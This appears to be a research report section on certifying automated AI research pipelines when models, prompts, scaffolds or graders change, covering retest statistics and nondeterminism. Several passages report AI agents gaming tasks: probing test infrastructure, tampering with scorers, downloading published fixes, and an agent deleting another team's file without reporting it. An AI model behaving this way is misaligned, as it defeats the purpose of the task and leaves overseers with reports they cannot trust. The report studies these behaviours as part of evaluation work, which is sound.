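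Some alarms matter very little. Chauvin and colleagues recorded one in 2025 in which the returned tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, probably because of a superficial change in how the provider split text into tokens. An operator should therefore retest the pipeline after an alarm and suspend the certificate in the meantime. This is stricter than the sample plan's rule for an announced new model, which lets the operator keep using the old version during the test, because after an unexplained change the old version may be gone. At the average rate across the 189 endpoints, a pipeline with four rented models would have three or four suspected changes a year, so the rule is practical if each retest is affordable.

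### What providers could have to disclose

Outside tests can show that something changed, but not what. The provider usually knows, but Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard shows that operators can find out little of this. The nine developers scored 44% on average, with OpenAI scoring highest and Meta lowest. Eight published release notes, but these covered new models and prices more reliably than changes in the behaviour of existing models. Only two published a list of which dated version each general name currently pointed to. The scores are based on public documents, so they measure visible disclosure and not what the companies do internally. One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence.

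European rules for general-purpose models use terms such as "material change" without clearly defining them, and the duties they create mostly apply to the model's weights. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead. If a change moves a model's abilities or refusals beyond a set threshold, or adds a dangerous ability, the provider would have to evaluate the model again in full. If the model's answers to a large fixed set of prompts drift beyond a threshold, the provider would have to update its documentation. And if the provider changes a hidden prompt, filter, router, tool or similar component, it would have to log and disclose the change within a fixed period, whether or not anyone has measured an effect.

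The duty to log component changes would help a research operator most because it doesn't depend on anyone judging whether a change is important. The other two duties depend on thresholds that Abraham and Bucknall offer only as illustrations. A provider could also keep its answers to the test prompts steady while its other answers drift. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting trusted outsiders use secret ones, which would reduce this problem but not remove it.

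In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic disclosed the policy but did not put a notice on each affected answer, so a log entry would not have been enough. For a certified pipeline, every response should include the name of the model that produced it and whether a safeguard altered it. Anthropic's responses now include the model.

A provider could also publish a fingerprint of what it serves. Replicate, one of the hosts in the study, identifies each deployment by a hash, a short code computed from the file, and keeps older versions available. An operator can record the hash in a certificate and check it later. A company with a closed model could also publish a hash, since it does not reveal the weights, but the operator would have to trust the company to report it honestly. Cryptographic proofs could remove the need for that trust, but Chauvin and colleagues note that one such method takes several minutes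 per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Operators also need permission to test. Six of the nine developers have terms that either ban benchmarking or restrict the development of competing products so broadly that the restriction might cover benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall recommend legal protection for good-faith testing in research, auditing and governance. The protection they describe could require a non-commercial purpose, so it might not cover a company that runs a research pipeline for profit.

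A duty of notice doesn't cover faults that the provider hasn't found. Anthropic could not have warned anyone about the misrouting in early August 2025 because it didn't know about it. Regulators could require providers to run cheap checks on every group of servers and report failures. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that providers use log-probability tracking internally for such checks, which they can do without showing the values to customers. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous monitoring after its 2025 faults.

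## Whether the size of an edit predicts the size of its effect

Risk tiers, which set how much testing a change needs, save work only if operators can tell in advance which changes will have small effects. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, because a computer can score their work. This evidence applies well to the parts of a research pipeline that write and run code, but less well to the parts that interpret results.

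### Three changes to Claude Code

The best-documented case is the run of complaints about Claude Code in early 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the program around the model.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought so long that the screen seemed frozen. Medium effort had scored slightly lower in internal tests but was much faster on most tasks, so Anthropic expected a small loss and told users about the change. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and on 7 April it reversed the change.

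The second change, on 26 March, was meant to save money and time. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it made each edit. After the change, the program was supposed to clear the old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away, but a bug made it clear the reasoning on every later turn of that session. The model kept working but increasingly had no record of its reasons, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

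The third change was a single line in the system prompt, the standing instructions Claude Code gives the model. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so when it launched on 16 April, Anthropic told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. The line had passed several weeks of internal testing. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt one at a time to measure each one's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

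Of the three changes, only the lower reasoning effort looked like it could make the answers worse. The caching change was a cost-saving measure, and the length limit looked stylistic.

### Why reviews and tests missed the faults

The caching bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which never happens in a test that runs without pausing. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. One of them, a change in how the program displayed the model's thinking, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

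The length limit went undetected simply because the first evaluations did not include the one that showed the drop. The complaints didn't help much at first either. Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a vague general decline, and Anthropic struggled to tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

Anthropic now runs every edit to Claude Code's system prompt, however short, through a broad set of evaluations for each model, and it continues to test the effect of individual lines. More of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code. Any change that might trade away intelligence will get a trial period, more evaluations and a gradual release.

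The rule for prompts is sound because nobody has to judge whether an edit is important. The rule for other changes still relies on somebody suspecting that a change might reduce intelligence, and the engineers who wrote the caching change had no reason to suspect that.

People running a research pipeline would probably notice such faults later than Claude Code's users did. InfoQ quotes a user who pointed out that a person working with the tool sees a drop in quality and corrects it, but in an automated pipeline nobody sees it until a few tasks later.

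### Prompt wording

A few added sentences can also have a large effect in the intended direction. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three versions of the prompt. The first had no rule about cheating, the second told the model to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search the internet for the answer, and the third listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% with the first prompt to 8.5% with the third.

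But the wording affected models differently. Four models cheated more when told not to, and some of the cheating moved from searching the web to probing the test's own infrastructure. Kouremetis and a set of audits covered 1,518 runs, one for each combination of model, task and prompt. With only 23 runs per model and prompt, a few of the increases could be chance, but the average drop in cheating is too large to be chance.

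An operator who shortened such a prompt to save tokens might delete the one sentence that kept the pipeline from cheating. The edit would look like tidying, and the pipeline's score could even go up, because cheating often produces the expected answer.

### Replacing the scaffolding

A large edit can also have almost no effect. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models through three coding scaffolds, or harnesses. Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at every step, OpenCode sends 7,000, and mini-SWE-agent sends 800 and gives the model a single command-line tool.

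Liu and Han also reran the same model in the same scaffold to measure how much of any difference was chance. The tasks were real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark. On the 45 hardest, replacing the whole scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same share as rerunning the old scaffold with nothing changed. Replacing the model changed 26%. On 445 other tasks, the scaffolds Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 percentage points, averaged over four models.

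The exceptions came from particular combinations of model and scaffold. With one Qwen model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on the larger set. The likely cause is a small difference in how scaffolds handle a response that reaches the model's length limit. Claude Code prompted the model to continue, while OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended this way and 33 of them failed. Those failures make up 7.4% of the 445 tasks, so they could account for most of the deficit, although the model would surely have failed some of those tasks anyway. When Liu and Han raised the limit on the affected tasks, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which is suggestive but could be chance.

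With a DeepSeek model, the same scaffold, OpenCode, did best, leading mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks but by less than 2 on the larger set. When Liu and Han turned off a small Qwen model's thinking, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose slightly in the other two scaffolds.

Other researchers report much bigger differences. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. Liu and Han advise caution about such gaps because most come from a single run of each combination, and part of the gap can come from how well the scaffold was connected to the benchmark. In one study they cite, the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. The adapter's effect still matters to a certifier, because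 the adapter is part of the pipeline too, and an operator might well consider it a minor detail.

Stronger models may depend less on their scaffolds. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists SWE-bench results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranging from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. Results for the later Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%, and part of that gap is due to the difference between the two models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three recent open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%.

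This is fairly good news for operators with strong models, but the pattern doesn't always hold. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds and found that stronger models varied less when a score of 0.8 on a task counted as success (a correlation of −0.73). The relationship disappeared when only full marks counted (+0.16). *Freehand* (Luo, 2026) presents a scaffold that leaves nearly every decision to the model. With leading models, it beat the scaffolds made by the models' own developers in all 11 settings, by 5.1 points on average and at about half the cost. With weaker models, the developers' scaffolds did better. Luo was testing Luo's own scaffold, but its lead in all 11 settings is unlikely to be due to chance.

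Under a change control plan, approvals of scaffolding changes should expire when the main model changes, and the full revalidation should use the scaffolding exactly as it will run.

### Which parts of the scaffolding are risky

The part of a pipeline that an edit changes may predict its effect better than the edit's size does. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding scaffold. They served the model from their own machine so that it could not change, and ran each release twice on 50 SWE-bench tasks. The success rate did not improve significantly across releases, but later releases used nearly twice as many tokens.

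They then looked for patterns in the code behind the better and worse releases. Drops in quality were most often associated with changes to two components, the layer that communicates with the model and the part that manages its context (what it sees of the conversation so far). Changes to security and to the system for adding extensions were usually harmless. Releases made up mostly of bug fixes used more tokens without solving more tasks. Releases with larger individual code changes used fewer tokens, the opposite of what someone sorting changes into tiers by size would expect.

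These are correlations from one project with one model, so a certifier should not adopt the list of risky components unchanged. The list does fit the Claude Code case, where the caching bug was a fault in context management. Ben Sghaier and colleagues also found that every example of declining quality they documented had passed all the project's automated checks, which test whether the scaffold's code works, not how well the model performs with it.

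*Sports Agent* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about sports data. Its prompts and skills went through 30 versions, each meant to fix failures seen in the one before. The system's score on a fixed test set rose from 78.2 to 89.0, but several versions scored lower than their predecessors because an update for one kind of failure could make the system worse at other tasks.

### Adding and removing tools

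Large changes to an AI's tools can also have little effect. Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code in one run and the command line in another. Both times, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score on the 45 hard tasks, presumably because it could do with one tool what it normally did with the other. Using a release of Claude Code from a year earlier made no more difference.

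In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents had internet access, and in 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models the agent downloaded the published fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network. Adding a web tool to a pipeline could likewise make its score on known-answer tasks jump, because the agent can look up the answers, without improving its research. The planted-fault tasks in the sample plan guard against this.

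Two parts of a pipeline can also use different versions of the same tool without anyone noticing. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* describes two scaffolds that gave the agent a different version of Node than the grader used (Node is a program that runs JavaScript). In 13 attempts, the agent rebuilt a component with its version of Node, and the grader then crashed. A record of tool versions that covered only the agent would not have revealed the mismatch.

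### What a better model gets newly wrong

A new model can raise the average score and still fail tasks that the old one passed. Suppose it changes the outcome of 26% of tasks, the median in Liu and Han's comparison, and raises the score by 10 points. It then solves 18% of tasks that the old model failed and fails 8% that the old model solved, where both figures are shares of all tasks. Some of those new failures would also have appeared in a rerun of the old model, while others come from real differences between the two.

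*ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for finding such losses in programming. It has the old and new models write code for the same tasks, ten times each, and checks whether the code is correct. It separately checks for faults such as syntax errors, missing imports (the lines that load the libraries a program needs) and slow execution.

The effect of replacing GPT-3.5-turbo with GPT-4o depended on the kind of task. On 164 short algorithm puzzles, GPT-4o wrote about 4 fewer incorrect programs per 100. On 1,140 tasks that used real software libraries, it wrote about 12 more per 100. It also left out necessary imports or declarations more often, in about 11 more programs per 100 on the puzzles and 52 more per 100 on the library tasks. An operator who had tested only puzzles would have approved the upgrade.

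GPT-4o-mini got more programs right than GPT-4o on both sets, but its code ran significantly slower on 80% of the puzzles, a difference that correctness tests don't show. In a pipeline like The AI Scientist, which stops any experiment after an hour, slower code could leave more experiments unfinished.

Further training can do similar damage. Abbassi and colleagues compared the open model CodeLlama with a version further trained on exercises in Kotlin, another programming language. On the Python puzzles, the retrained version wrote slightly more correct programs, but about 13 more of every 100 programs had syntax errors, perhaps because it had begun to mix up the two languages.

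All these models date from 2023 and 2024, and their particular weaknesses are no longer current. Liu and Han report a more recent example. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which took over requests for V4 Flash on 10 September, solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each of two runs in OpenCode, compared with 19 for the old model. In mini-SWE-agent it solved 21 and 20, compared with 22 for the old model. The replacement looked like a big improvement to OpenCode users and like no change, or a slight loss, to mini-SWE-agent users. With 45 tasks and one run of the old model in each scaffold, luck may explain part of this, but an operator could not have predicted either result from DeepSeek's benchmark scores.

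### A different kind of error

Two models with the same score can also fail in different ways, some of them worse for research. Gray Swan, a security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which runs each model through 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

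Cheating rates vary widely, even among models from the same company. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, and Gemini 4 Neon, released less than a week after Hydrogen, in 8.0%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol differed little, at 0.8% and 1.1%.

Liu and Han ran both Claude models in Claude Code on the 45 hard tasks. Opus 5 solved 36, 35 and 35 in three runs, and Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36. The upgrade barely changed the score, but it cut cheating by more than two thirds on Gray Swan's measure. An operator who downgraded, perhaps to save money, would see almost the same score from a pipeline that cheated over three times as often.

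Gray Swan's figures are uncertain (the plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), and its scenarios are not research projects. A model's rate in a particular pipeline will also depend on the prompt, as Kouremetis found. Still, many of the models differ by far more than the uncertainty.

Suppose the invented pipeline gets 40 of 200 answers wrong, all through honest mistakes, and reviewers catch 70% of them, so 12 wrong findings get through. A new model gets only 30 wrong, but 14 of these come from cheating, such as dropping the data that spoiled a result. If reviewers catch 70% of the honest mistakes but only 20% of the cheating, about 5 of the 16 honest mistakes and 11 of the 14 cheated results get through. The pipeline's score rises from 80% to 85%, but it releases about 16 false findings instead of 12.

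In practice the score may not even show the 30 errors. On Kouremetis's tasks, models that weren't instructed not to cheat passed 41.5% on average, but only 26.1% when passes obtained by cheating are excluded. A retest that checks only final answers would attribute the difference to the pipeline's ability. The certifier has to read the transcripts, or have a monitor read them, and record cheating as a separate result.

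An operator also cannot rank models once and for all by how safe they are to swap in. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a document that the agent reads. A research pipeline that reads papers from the web needs both to resist these attacks and to avoid cheating, and a swap may help with one and hurt the other.

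### How to assign the tier

An operator who runs a quick test after every edit, and a longer one only if the score moves, can miss the changes that matter. Anthropic's length limit passed weeks of testing because the evaluation that would have caught it wasn't in the set, and more tasks of the same kind might have missed it too.

The type of edit is a better starting point than its size, provided edits are classified by what they can affect. The rule that any change to the text a model reads gets at least a focused retest should also cover changes to the model's own earlier reasoning. The caching change would then have needed a retest, even though its developers expected it to have no effect on answers. Edits that change what the model can find or do, or how its work is scored, should also get at least a focused retest.

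The measured effect of an edit should then be able to raise its testing tier but never lower it. If a focused retest shows many changed outcomes, more cheating or a jump in token use, the operator goes on to a full revalidation. If the retest shows little change, the operator can stop at the tier the plan assigned but should still run the test next time.

The focused retest in the sample plan also needs fixing, because it runs only the tasks that the certifier expects a reworded prompt to affect. Nobody at Anthropic expected a limit on length to affect coding, but it did, so the retest should include some tasks from the other groups. At least one task should also include a long pause partway through, because the Claude Code bug appeared after a pause. A drug maker's filling-line test similarly includes the interruptions of a normal shift.

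## Whether a retest can separate a real decline from run-to-run variation

Whatever tier a change falls into, its retest score would probably have moved a little even if nobody had changed anything. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents optimise programs, includes three runs of the same agents on the same tasks. The best agent scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2%. An operator who had reworded a prompt just before the third run would probably have credited the new wording with the improvement.

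### Where the variation comes from

Some of the variation is deliberate, because the software picks each token at random. The operator can turn this off by setting the temperature, which controls the amount of randomness, to 0. Identical requests should then get identical answers.

Repeated runs of the same prompt often produce different answers, even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a 2025 experiment in which the company sent an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which came up 78 times. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

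Rounding and shared servers together cause this variation. A computer stores only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. If it adds 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracts 10<sup>20</sup>, it gets 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but if it cancels the two large numbers first, it gets 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the graphics processor splits up the additions differently for different batch sizes. A user's answer therefore depends on how busy the server is, which the user can neither see nor control.

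Other parts of the system also cause variation between runs. Some large models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and *DiFR* (2025) notes that the choice can depend on the other requests in the batch. *Vosti* (2026) describes how serving software can change results when it splits up a long prompt or reuses computation stored from an earlier request. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the GPUs also affect results, especially for models that reason at length before answering.

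One different word can lead an agent to a different course of action. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures, running each combination ten times on the 500 software bugs of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. Two runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their tokens. On one task, at temperature 0, two runs began with the same 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first guessed which file to look in and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

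The best and worst scores from ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce this spread, and it cut one model's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%, so lowering the temperature may weaken a pipeline without making its results steadier.

Research pipelines vary in their conclusions as well as their code. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI agents tested the same hypothesis on the same data, and separate runs often disagreed about whether the data supported it. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 Claude Code agents tested six hypotheses about stock market data. Much of the disagreement came from differences between models, because each model consistently favoured particular measures. Enough repeated runs will average out one model's random reversals, but not a new model's preference for a different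 measure.

### Making identical requests give identical answers

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the addition routines so that they always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. On a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the new routines, and 42 seconds after the company improved one of them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used serving program, built on this work.

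Making output deterministic can slow a shared server even more. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 11 requests together and found that making just one of them deterministic cut the server's output by 56%, because every request in the batch had to use the slow routines. Their alternative method generates text at full speed, then rechecks it in fixed-size groups of tokens and goes back to the last matching token if anything differs. More than half of the requests never had to go back.

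Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, measured losses of up to 74% with the fixed-order routines. They kept the fast routines and padded each batch to a constant size, which also keeps the order of additions constant. This more than doubled output compared with the fixed-order routines on all three models tested. Padding works best when many requests run at once, as they would in a retest. The guarantee holds only while the hardware, software and number format stay the same, so it no longer applies after some of the changes that a retest is meant to examine. An operator who rents a closed model can't install any of these fixes and depends on the provider to do it.

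A pipeline that gives identical outputs can still be wrong, for example by applying the wrong statistical test to a task every time. Determinism can also hide how close a result was. In the example from Bjarnason and colleagues, a deterministic agent would either always solve the task or always fail it, depending on which phrase its software happened to favour. A harmless edit to the prompt could then flip the result from right to wrong, and the operator would have no sign that luck was involved. Comparing two versions fairly still takes many tasks, or many runs with different random choices.

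Determinism is more useful for showing that an edit had no effect. If the operator reorganises the scaffolding code and every output on the test tasks stays identical, the edit made no difference on those tasks. That is good evidence for putting the edit in the record-only tier.

### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

The lack of a significant difference between the old and new scores isn't enough reason to approve a change. Suppose the old version of the invented pipeline gets 160 of 200 tasks right and the new one gets 148 of a different 200. The score drops 6 percentage points, and the usual test gives a p-value of about 0.15, which is not significant. But the 95% interval for the true difference runs from 14 points worse to 2 points better, so the data are consistent with a large decline as well as with no decline.

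Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, describe reading a non-significant result as "no difference" as one of the most widespread mistakes in the scientific literature. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical studies that investigated or claimed equivalence. In 59 of them, the researchers concluded that two treatments were equivalent because a test found no significant difference.

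If a change is approved whenever a retest finds no significant decline, a smaller test makes it more likely that a worse version will be approved. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents after a change, starts from the assumption that the new version is no worse and tests for evidence against it. With 200 tasks per version and a 5% false-alarm rate, a test of this kind would miss a real drop from 80% to 75% about two times in three. With 20 tasks, it would miss the drop about nine times in ten. An operator can reduce this risk by using *AgentAssay*'s formula for the number of runs needed to catch a drop of a given size.

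A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the new version. The certifier starts by assuming that the new version is worse than the old one by at least a margin *m*, and approves the change only if the results make that assumption implausible:

$$H_0: p_{\text{new}}-p_{\text{old}}\le -m \qquad\qquad H_1: p_{\text{new}}-p_{\text{old}}> -m$$

Here *p* is the true share of tasks that each version gets right. The new version passes if

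$$\hat p_{\text{new}}-\hat p_{\text{old}}-1.645\times SE>-m$$

The hats mark the measured shares, and *SE* is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the measured difference. With the factor 1.645, a version exactly *m* worse than the old one has a 5% chance of passing, and an even worse version has a smaller chance. In the example, the left side is −6 − 1.645 × 4.2, or about −13 points, so the new version fails whether the margin is 5 or 10 points.

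Under this rule, too little testing makes a change harder to approve. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) applies it to AI agents that analyse compiled software, checking whether they fall more than one point short of the best human experts on a scale of understanding.

The margin should be the largest loss the certifier would accept, and should not be chosen to make the test convenient. For a pipeline that answers 100 questions a week, a 5-percentage-point margin means accepting up to five more wrong answers a week, and the certifier may have to accept another loss of that size at the next change.

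### How many tasks the retest needs

If both versions of the invented pipeline really get 80% right, and each runs on its own 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference is 4 points:

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.8\times 0.2}{200}}=0.04$$

The 95% interval for the difference between two batches is about 8 points either way. Two batches from an unchanged pipeline would differ by more than 4 points about a third of the time.

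Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, sets out the number of tasks, *n*, that a test with margin *m* needs:

$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,\sigma^2}{m^2}$$

The 1.645 again sets the chance of approving a version that is *m* worse at 5%. The 0.842 gives an equally good version an 80% chance of passing. If the versions run on separate tasks, σ² is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.32 here. If they run on the same tasks, σ² is the share of tasks on which one version succeeds and the other fails. The numbers below are rounded.

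| Design | Margin | Runs per version, 5% error | Runs per version, 2.5% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks | 5 points | 790 | 1,000 |
| Separate tasks | 10 points | 200 | 250 |
| Same tasks, 10% change outcome | 5 points | 250 | 310 |
| Same tasks, 10% change outcome | 10 points | 60 | 80 |
| Same tasks, 26% change outcome | 5 points | 640 | 820 |

The last column uses the stricter error rate from the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025).

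Retesting on the same tasks reduces noise so much because some tasks are much easier than others. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. The stable cases add almost no noise to the comparison. If every task were equally hard, with an 80% chance of success, about 32% of outcomes would change between two runs of the same version, and reusing the tasks would not reduce noise at all.

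Assuming that 10% of outcomes change is reasonable for a small edit but optimistic for a new model, so the last row of the table uses the 26% that Liu and Han found when they replaced the model.

A 200-task retest is slightly too small for a 5-point margin, even when few outcomes change. Suppose 20 of the 200 outcomes change, 12 from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right. The score drops by 2 points, and an ordinary significance test finds no significant difference (*p* = 0.5). But the lower limit in the non-inferiority test is −5.7 points, so the new version fails with a 5-point margin and passes with a 10-point one.

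All these numbers assume that the two versions are equally good, which *Superiority and non-inferiority* describes as the convention for this kind of test. The test needs about 680 tasks instead of 250 if the new version is actually 2 points worse, and about 130 if it is 2 points better.

The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. If several tasks share a dataset, one misreading of it can spoil them all. If the 200 tasks come in 40 families of five, and changes within a family have a correlation of 0.25, the set is only as informative as 100 independent tasks. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives methods for calculating sample sizes with clustered data.

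Singh uses the formula to show that two models are equivalent, meaning that the new one is neither much worse nor much better. At the sample size the formula gives, two equally good models have only about a 60% chance of passing both halves of the test. The equivalence formula in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* corrects for this, and Singh's figure of 2,730 questions for one comparison of compressed models should be nearer 3,800. A retest after a change only needs to show that the pipeline has not become much worse, so the table is unaffected.

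### What repeated runs add

Running each task several times averages out random variation between runs. With 200 tasks, one run of each version and 10% of outcomes changing between versions, the smallest margin the test can support is 5.6 points. Three runs of each version reduce this to 3.2 points if all the changes are due to chance.

Some of the changes in task results between versions probably aren't random. A new model may always solve a task that the old one always failed, and more runs won't remove that difference. If half of the changes are of this kind, three runs support a margin of 4.5 points, and no number of runs can bring it below 3.9. A smaller margin requires new tasks, because the 200 are only a sample of the questions the pipeline might face. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference takes about 9 runs of each version on their 500 tasks, and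 a 1-point difference about 36.

This means the sample plan for the invented pipeline needs correcting. It lets a new model pass with an average of at least 150 of 200 over three runs, when the old model averages 160. But a model whose true average is exactly 150 would pass about half the time. If 10% of outcomes change from run to run by luck alone, the certifier should require an average of a little over 154 to reduce that chance to 5%. For each group of 50 tasks, the new version should score no more than about 3 below the old one, instead of the 5 the plan allows. An equally good version would still pass each of these checks almost 99% of the time.

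The certifier should fix the margin, the number of runs and the exact statistical method before the retest, so that the operator can't choose whichever gives a pass. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tested whether compressed coding models were non-inferior to more precise versions on 542 tasks, using a 3-point margin chosen after the results were in. For two model sizes, one method gave a *p*-value of 0.051 and another gave 0.041, so whether those models passed at the 5% level depended on the method.

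### Rare but serious errors

A pipeline that gets one task in five wrong gives the certifier plenty of errors to count. Some errors are much rarer and more damaging, such as inventing the data for an experiment that crashed. If a pipeline does this at a rate *r*, the chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

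$$r_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 clean runs, the upper limit on the rate of invented data is just under 1%. At 100 questions a week, the pipeline could still invent data about once a week. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the certifier needs about 3,000 clean runs.

A clean retest is also weak evidence that a change was harmless. Suppose an edit raises the rate of invented data from 0.1% to 0.5%. The new version would still have a 22% chance of producing no cases in 300 runs. Failing any version with one confirmed case doesn't solve this, because the old version would also fail about a quarter of retests.

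The 300 runs also have to be varied. If none of the 30 tasks uses a dataset with missing values, running each task ten times provides little evidence about a fault that appears only when values are missing.

The certifier can learn more from tasks that make the error more likely. For example, the main experiment might fail shortly before the time limit, with an obvious way to fill in the missing numbers. Gray Swan's cheating scenarios work in a similar way. If an edit raises the error rate on such tasks from 4% to 8%, comparing 300 runs of each version would detect the increase about two times in three. The comparison shows whether the new version is more prone to the error than the old one, though not how often the error happens in ordinary work.

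### When the grader changes too

A score also depends on how the certifier marks the answers. Singh gives an extreme example from a mathematics test, in which changing the rule that extracts the final answer raised the score for the same model output from 23.2% to 56.6%.

Many certifiers would use a language model to decide whether a report reached the right conclusion, and that model will also be updated. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models grade the same machine-learning proposals. Qwen's new version was more lenient, though many people expect newer graders to be harsher, and Gemma's was possibly a little stricter. Mistral's new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific and sensible comments on each one. An automated pipeline that reads only the score would have kept running without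 detecting the change.

If the pipeline had kept the top 30% of proposals, the new version would have replaced 37% of the selection for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral. Regrading with the same version also changes the selection, but the new version added 12, 35 and 14 percentage points, respectively, to that ordinary variation.

If the new grader is harsher or more lenient by a constant amount, the certifier can adjust its scores. If it ranks the work differently, no adjustment can restore the old order, so the certifier has to regrade everything with the new grader or keep using the old one. If the new grader gives almost everything the same score, the certifier shouldn't use it.

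Zhang and Yang propose telling these cases apart with about 200 grading calls on a small set of proposals of known quality. They set the thresholds after seeing much of their data, but the test gave a sensible diagnosis on two later pairs of models. The test can still understate the problem. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gave different pass-or-fail results for 12.5% of the proposals in the small set, but for 33% in the larger pool. Adjusting the scores reduced the 33% to 19%.

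In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer versions. Scores shifted in all five pairs, by as much as 133 points out of 1,000 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. When both versions graded the same 20 essays, a simple test usually detected the four larger shifts. Detecting the smallest, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

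Human-scored examples, known as anchors, can put two graders on the same scale. With 100 human-scored essays for each version, Sunkavalli removed almost all of the false 133-point decline on average, and the remaining error was within 13 points in 95% of cases. Individual grades were much less reliable, and one harsh grader still put 26% of essays on the wrong side of a pass mark after a similar adjustment.

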